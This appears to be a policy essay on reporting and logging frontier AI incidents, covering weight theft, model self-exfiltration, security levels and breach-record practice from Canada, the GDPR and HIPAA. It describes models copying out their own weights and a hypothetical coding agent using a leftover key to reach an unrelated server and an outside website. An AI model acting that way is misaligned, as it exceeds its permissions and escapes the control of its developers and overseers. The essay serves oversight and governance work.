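The second happened to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. Because the model was still on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, they could cut the group off once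 they had identified its accounts, which a developer can't do with stolen weights. The event still deserved a prompt report, since Anthropic had restricted the model to control who could use its hacking abilities.

When a model copies its own weights out, known as self-exfiltration, the incident is both a theft and a loss of control. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries this as a kind of insider threat. Many of the defences against foreign spies would also work against it, but their first draft includes none specifically for misaligned models. To copy itself out, a model would need hacking skills much like those OpenAI described after the Hugging Face break-in.

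A developer may have a better chance of stopping a model that has copied itself to outside computers than a copy in a spy's hands. The model needs powerful computers to run, and the company that owns them could switch them off if told in time, which is a good reason to require notice within 24 hours. If the model has only copied itself from one of the developer's servers to another, the developer still controls both, so the lighter rule for contained misbehaviour is enough.

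### Known cases and current protections

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The incidents made public since then seem to have involved something else, such as the Claude Code source files or access to Mythos.

The most ambiguous case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the second attack, they reached development machines, ran their own software on them and got access to billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks has not reported a theft of weights, but "other AI-related data" could include them. Many of the models it runs are free to download, so a stolen copy of one would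 matter little, but a stolen copy of a customer's private model would matter more.

The Fireworks case also shows why companies that host models should have to tell developers at once when weights are stolen. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, learned only on 6 November that the attackers in the second breach might have reached its customers' data. Fireworks notified customers of that breach on 9 November, more than two weeks after the attack. If a host took that long to tell a developer that a frontier model's weights had been stolen, the developer couldn't meet a reporting deadline of two weeks or less from the theft.

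The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. A skilled thief might leave no obvious trace, and a developer that noticed a theft would often have no legal duty to tell anyone. A report under the EU's Code would go to the AI Office, not to the public.

Current protections probably could not stop a determined state. RAND's study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, set out five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and most insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

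The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were somewhere between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is one person's impression, but *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also puts current best practice below level 5. Anthropic's target in late 2025, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, and against state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods.

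Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years, but that level 5 would take at least five years and need government help. The task force behind Thiergart's draft standard hopes for level 5 in 2028 or 2029, which looks optimistic beside that estimate. Several people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have some interest in making the problem look large. RAND told the paper's independent reviewers about those interests and asked them to check for bias. Even on the faster timetable, developers' models will be vulnerable to theft by a capable state for the next few years.

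### One theft under three rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 thieves use an administrator's password to reach the weights of a frontier model with an eight-month lead. They copy the weights slowly to avoid attention and finish on 12 March. On 20 March staff notice strange traffic, and on 27 March they confirm that the thieves took a full, readable copy. On 10 June somebody uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The police find the model on a seized server on 20 August and tell the developer.

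| Rule | When the first report is due | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's earlier bill | 30 March, or perhaps not at all | 72 hours, but only with demonstrable evidence that critical harm has become more likely |
| EU Code of Practice | 1 April | Five days after the developer learns of the theft |
| SB 53 | 4 September, or never | 15 days after the developer discovers that the theft led to a death |

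New York's earlier bill would have produced the fastest report if the thieves had advertised the model to criminals, but perhaps no report if they had kept quiet. The law New York passed has the same injury condition as California's, so its 72-hour deadline would only move the report from September to 23 August.

The Code's date is not completely certain either, because an official might decide that the developer knew enough on 20 March, but that would change the date by a week at most. The SB 53 report comes five months after the European one, and it would never have been due if the police had not found the server. By 4 September, nearly six months of the model's eight-month lead would have passed, so California would learn of the theft after the copy had lost most of its extra danger.

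California requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But if those protections fail and weights are stolen, the developer has to tell the state only if somebody gets hurt.

A report on 1 April would have given the authorities ten weeks before the attack on the hospital. They couldn't have recovered the copy, and a vague warning about hackers might not have helped the hospital, but the developer still had the original model. The developer could have used it to search common hospital software for flaws that the thieves might find, and software companies could then have fixed them. Even if these steps prevented only 1% of a possible billion-dollar loss, a report would be worthwhile under the break-even formula whenever the chance of that loss was above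 0.2%. The chance would almost certainly be that high if a criminal had a usable copy of a dangerous model.

### Objections to reporting every copy at once

The police may want to watch a thief without revealing that anyone has noticed the theft. If the suspect is an employee, even a rumour inside the company could lead them to destroy evidence. This is a strong argument against an immediate public announcement, but not against a confidential notice to a few officials. Governments also have information a company lacks. An intelligence agency might already know who the thieves are, or that they have attacked two other developers. The law could let officials delay any wider warning while an investigation needs secrecy, provided somebody regularly reviews the delay.

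Reports could also help future thieves. A file describing how people had broken into each leading developer would be extremely valuable to them, and the government office holding it might be easier to hack than the developers. Gekker and colleagues recommend treating any system for sharing incident reports as a high-value target that needs strong protection. The companies' names are already well known, so the sensitive part is the method of entry. The first notice could leave out the method and state only which model was stolen, when, whether the copy is usable and whether the developer has closed the route the thief used. Investigators could collect the technical details in person.

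SB 53's confidentiality rules keep incident reports from being published and sensitive security details out of the state's annual summary, but they don't stop hackers from stealing the reports. A developer covered by three state laws and the EU's Code might have to send accounts of the same theft to four offices, and each extra copy gives hackers another chance to steal the details. It would be safer to send the details to one well-protected body, which could send the others a short alert.

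The hardest objection is that developers may not know whether anyone has copied the weights. Gekker and colleagues note that there are still no clear methods for detecting model theft or attributing it. If the law covered only "confirmed" copies, a company with poor logs might be unable to confirm one for months, much as Brinks couldn't tell which customers had looked at other people's alarm systems. But staff would have to report each odd spike in network traffic if the law covered every suspicion.

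A reasonable compromise would be to adapt HIPAA's approach to health data. Once a developer has good reason to believe an intruder could read the weights, the law could presume the intruder copied them unless the developer shows that copying was unlikely. Few systems should hold readable weights, so the presumption should rarely apply.

Good security would also make it easier to rebut the presumption that the whole model was stolen. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the limit meant that copying out a one-terabyte model took a year, an intruder with a week of access could take only about 2% of it, or roughly a fifth after compressing it tenfold. The developer could then report a partial copy at most. Without a limit or reliable logs, the developer would have to report the theft of the whole model.

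### What a rule on weights would miss

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation happens through many separate requests over weeks or months, so there is no obvious moment to start a 24-hour reporting clock. Grouped reports, like those for misuse, would suit it better.

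Thieves can also take the knowledge of how to train a model. According to a later RAND study, this knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and even what someone can read on a colleague's screen. A former Google engineer has been convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Such a theft could eventually matter as much as a stolen model, but the thief would still need the money, chips and data to train one. A rule covering every leaked idea would also cover engineers who change jobs and remember what they learned. It seems better to limit the 24-hour duty to weights and leave most trade secret thefts to the police and the courts.

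## Records of incidents below the threshold

Any reporting threshold for rogue agents, misuse or stolen weights leaves some incidents unreported, and the developer decides which ones. Records of these incidents let a regulator review those decisions later and disagree with them. Lawmakers can then set a fairly high harm threshold without having to trust the developer about everything below it.

### What breach laws make companies write down

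Canada's *Breach of Security Safeguards Regulations* (2018) require a company to keep a record of every breach for 24 months from the day it determines that the breach occurred. The record must contain whatever the privacy commissioner needs to verify that the company reported what it should have.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *What you need to know about mandatory reporting of breaches* says a breach record should include at least the date, the circumstances, the type of information and whether the company told the regulator or the people affected. The record should also include enough detail to check the company's risk assessment, such as a short explanation of why there was no real risk of significant harm. It usually doesn't need names. The regulator can ask for a copy, and a company that knowingly fails to keep records commits an offence.

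Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires a company to document the facts of every breach, its effects and what the company did about it. If a power cut stops a call centre from opening customer files for a few minutes, the company has to record the breach but doesn't have to report it. The GDPR sets no retention period for these records. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2020) fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately. Because the fine covered both failures, we can't tell from it how much a company would be fined for inadequate records alone.

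Under HIPAA, a hospital must log each breach that affects fewer than 500 people and report it to the federal health department within 60 days after the end of the year, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The hospital must also tell the affected patients. The log is therefore closer to a delayed report than to a record of incidents below a reporting threshold.

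Under HIPAA, the incidents below the threshold are improper disclosures that a hospital decides were not breaches. eCFR's *§ 164.414 Administrative requirements and burden of proof* requires the hospital to prove that such a decision was right, which would be hard without a written risk assessment. The hospital must keep the log and similar documents for six years and show them to the health secretary on request, according to the law firm Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*.

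### What Canada's inspectors found

In 2019 the Canadian regulator examined 237 breach records from seven phone companies. Nearly all included the date and circumstances of the breach and the type of information involved. But in 40% of them, the company had not explained its risk assessment well enough for the regulator to understand it.

In one case, a customer service agent gave someone access to another person's account. The company recorded that there was no real risk of significant harm, but not why. When the regulator asked, the company explained that the agent had noticed the mistake immediately and that the customer had confirmed the other person was a relative who could be authorised. This was a good reason, and the company could have recorded it in two sentences.

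Even the records that explained the decision were often incomplete. Of these, 55% considered only the probability of misuse, 13% only sensitivity, and 32% both. Only about a fifth of all 237 records therefore covered both factors in Canada's test. Five of the seven companies used a checklist to assess risk, so doing so did not ensure complete records.

The inspectors found that a fifth of the records described possibly reportable breaches, but that figure combines cases where the regulator disagreed with the company and cases where the record had too little detail to judge. The sample also came from one industry in the first year or so of the duty. The result is still good evidence that companies find it much easier to record what happened than to justify their decisions.

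The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also looked for events that seemed to be missing from the records. Loss accounted for 1% of the records and theft for 4%, compared with 11% and 8% of the breaches that organisations had reported to it. The difference surprised the Office, which suggested that companies check whether front-line staff knew how to spot and report a breach. Phone companies may lose fewer laptops than other businesses, but the comparison is an easy way to find gaps in a log.

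### A log that nobody searches

The US yearly log is far larger, with organisations reporting 74,299 breaches affecting fewer than 500 people in 2024, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. These breaches affected about 340,000 people, an average of fewer than five per breach. The office opened investigations into all 663 breaches affecting 500 or more people that year, but into only two of the smaller ones.

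Most small breaches don't deserve an investigation, since many involve a letter or test result sent to the wrong patient. But a clinic that sends 40 test results a year to the wrong patients probably has a faulty system, and someone has to notice that all 40 reports came from the same clinic. In 2015, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OCR Should Strengthen Its Followup of Breaches of Patient Health Information* found that the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) did not record small breaches in its case-tracking system. Staff also had no standard way to enter an organisation's name, which made repeat offenders harder to find.

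The office agreed to fix these problems, and in August 2016 it announced closer scrutiny of small breaches because their causes may reveal wider failings (Dowell 2016, *Small Breaches Matter Too*). AAPC, a trade association for medical coders, notes in *Prepare Yourself for Heightened OCR Scrutiny of Small Breaches* that regional offices may also consider whether an organisation reports fewer small breaches than its peers. This is sensible because an empty log can mean either that a hospital is very careful or that it isn't looking. With only two investigations in 2024, though, a hospital with an empty log would have had little reason to expect one.

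### What AI rules require below the line

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. But the Code doesn't clearly require companies to log near misses that aren't followed by a serious incident, so evidence of a pattern among them may be gone by the time anyone needs it.

SB 53 doesn't require a log of lesser events, so a developer that decides an escaped agent falls below California's threshold doesn't have to record its reasons. If it does, the Office of Emergency Services has no right under the law to inspect them. OpenAI may well keep such records anyway under its internal incident plan.

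Organisations disagree about whether near misses are incidents. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite CSET's work as an argument for mandatory reporting of near misses and all incidents, however minor.

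Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also limit "AI incident" to events with actual consequences, but they treat sharing near misses as part of being prepared. They assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

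Lawmakers can require records before they settle this disagreement, because a law can define an incident narrowly for reporting and broadly for recording, as Canada does with breaches. Adopting CSET's position would produce a lot of reports about trivial events. A log of the same events would give the authority most of the information and let it choose what to read.

### An AI incident record, filled in

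A useful record must let someone who wasn't involved check the decision months later. Sidhu and colleagues' template for incident reports has two features worth copying. Reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and they describe what the system did separately from what might have caused it.

Suppose that in May 2027 a developer's coding agent is fixing a failed software test. It finds an access key, a kind of password for software, that an engineer left in an old file. The agent uses the key to get into a company server unrelated to its task and then tries to contact an outside website.

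| Field | What to write | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the model did, and when it started, ended and came to light | 4 May, 02:10 to 02:25 (known). Agent used a leftover key to open an internal server, then tried to reach an outside website. Staff found this on 6 May |
| Model | Version, tools, permissions and dangerous capabilities | Coding model 3.2, internal use only. Can run commands and exploit known software flaws, but rarely finds new ones |
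| Safeguards that failed | Anything that should have prevented or caught the event | Engineer had not deleted the key. Live monitor raised no alert |
| Safeguards that held | Anything that limited the event | Firewall blocked the website. Key allowed the agent to read files but not change them |
| Severity | Actual harm, and the worst credible harm | No actual harm. Up to $1 million if an agent damaged another company's systems this way (estimated) |
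| Probability | A range, and why harm did not occur | 0.2% to 1% (estimated). Firewall held, and staff have cancelled the key |
| Decision | Whether to report, who decided and when | Not reported. Incident lead and an independent safety reviewer agreed on 7 May |
| Reasons | The rule and the facts that decided it | Agent stayed inside company systems and did not disable monitoring. Expected benefit of a notice was below its cost |
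| What would reopen it | New facts that would change the decision | Two more agents using leftover keys within six months |

The break-even formula supports this decision. Even if an incident had a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, a notice that prevented a tenth of the loss would save $1,000 on average but cost about $2,000 to write and read.

An inspector who disagreed with one of the figures could replace it and see whether the answer changes. If the server held login details for a hospital's network, the worst credible harm might be $10 million. A notice would then save $10,000, and the company should have sent one. Without the figures and reasons, the inspector would learn only that somebody had thought the event was minor.

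Records need separate fields for severity and probability because the Canadian companies often recorded only one of them. The probability will still be mostly a guess. The recorded reason for the guess matters more than the number because an inspector can check the reason, for example by confirming that a firewall blocked the connection.

### What forces an entry

Canada can require a record of every breach because companies have some idea of what a breach is. A law can't require a record of every AI error, since a chatbot that gets a date wrong would need an entry. It could instead name events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are:

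- A model uses access, tools or data that nobody authorised it to use.
- A safeguard against severe harm fails, even if another one holds.
- Staff stop a model or withdraw its permissions because of something it did.
- Someone inside or outside the company asks whether an event is reportable, and the company decides that it isn't.

The first of these would have covered the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026. The last matters most for checking the threshold because it covers the decisions a regulator would want to review.

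For serious alerts, the software could open a log entry automatically and require a person to give a reason for closing it. A busy or embarrassed employee would then have to act to hide an event, whereas with manual logging they could simply not record it. Ordinary misuse is too common for individual entries, so the log should record refused requests and routine bans as totals.

Automatic entries won't cover events the monitors miss. A company should also log events it learns about through outside complaints, searches of old transcripts or notices from other companies, and record the date of discovery separately from the date of the event. In Anthropic's case, those dates were about seven months apart.

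### Keeping and inspecting the records

Only one of the seven Canadian phone companies had a clear process for retaining its records, even though the law required keeping them for just two years. The Canadian regulator suggests keeping them longer if that helps identify trends. Five years, as in the EU's Code, seems about right for AI, because investigators may take years to connect a stolen model or a group of attackers to earlier events.

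The conversations behind an entry may contain a user's medical history or a company's secrets, so a developer could keep the short entry for five years and the full conversation only while investigators need it. The developer should also store the entries so that neither people nor the model can change them without leaving a trace, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend for monitoring logs generally.

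Inspectors can check a random sample of the log instead of reading every entry. If a developer had logged 2,000 incidents and wrongly failed to report 5% of them, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of these unreported incidents. The inspectors should choose the sample themselves, and they should also compare some raw monitoring data with the log, because a sample of entries can't reveal an incident that nobody logged.

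### Why companies write vague records

The sample entry above would greatly help anyone suing the developer, because in it the developer admits that an engineer left a key unsecured and that the monitor missed an agent using it. A cautious lawyer might prefer "minor permissions issue, resolved", which would be useless to an inspector.

Some of the Canadian companies withheld all or part of their records by claiming solicitor-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The regulator replied that a company may need to withhold the advice but must still provide the information the law requires. AI developers could avoid much of this dispute by putting the facts and reasons in the incident record and keeping the lawyers' opinions elsewhere.

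Aviation deals with the fear of punishment more directly. American pilots can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. Europe's no-blame system similarly doesn't protect wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

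Removing names from incident reports would hide their source less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misheard the same instruction, but only a few companies could have trained a model that broke out of a particular kind of test. Aviation's protections also mainly help individuals, while an AI incident record belongs to a company, which has legal risks and a share price to consider.

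The protection from punishment is easier to copy. A safe harbour for prompt incident reports could also cover honest log entries. The company would lose that protection if it falsified an entry or left out something important. Engineers who record their own mistakes should also be protected from discipline, because otherwise they will mostly record other people's mistakes.

### When small events become a report

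Suppose the developer from the earlier example has two more incidents. On 9 June, an agent on the testing team uses an old key to read another team's files. On 21 July, a customer service agent uses an old key to open a billing database. Staff stop both agents quickly, nobody is hurt, and each incident alone would justify the same decision as in May.

The calculation changes when the incidents are considered together. Three incidents in eleven weeks is roughly one a month, so the developer should expect about twelve more over the next year unless it fixes the cause. At a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each time, the expected loss is $120,000. A notice that prevented a tenth of that would save $12,000, six times its cost. Even at the 0.2% estimate, it would save $2,400, still slightly more than it costs.

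The July incident also meets the condition for reopening the May decision. The developer should send one notice covering all three events, explain that cancelling keys one at a time hasn't worked, and set out how it will find the remaining keys.

The log can reveal a shared cause only if someone connects the entries. The coding team might have filed its incident under "credentials", the testing team under "permissions" and the customer service team under "privacy". The log therefore needs a shared list of specific causes, and someone outside those teams should search the log every month for related incidents, as EU banks do for technology failures.

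An authority could look for repeated incidents across companies if each developer sent it a short summary of its log every three months. If five developers had each logged one case of an agent using an access key left in an old file, the authority could ask all five to check their old files for such keys.
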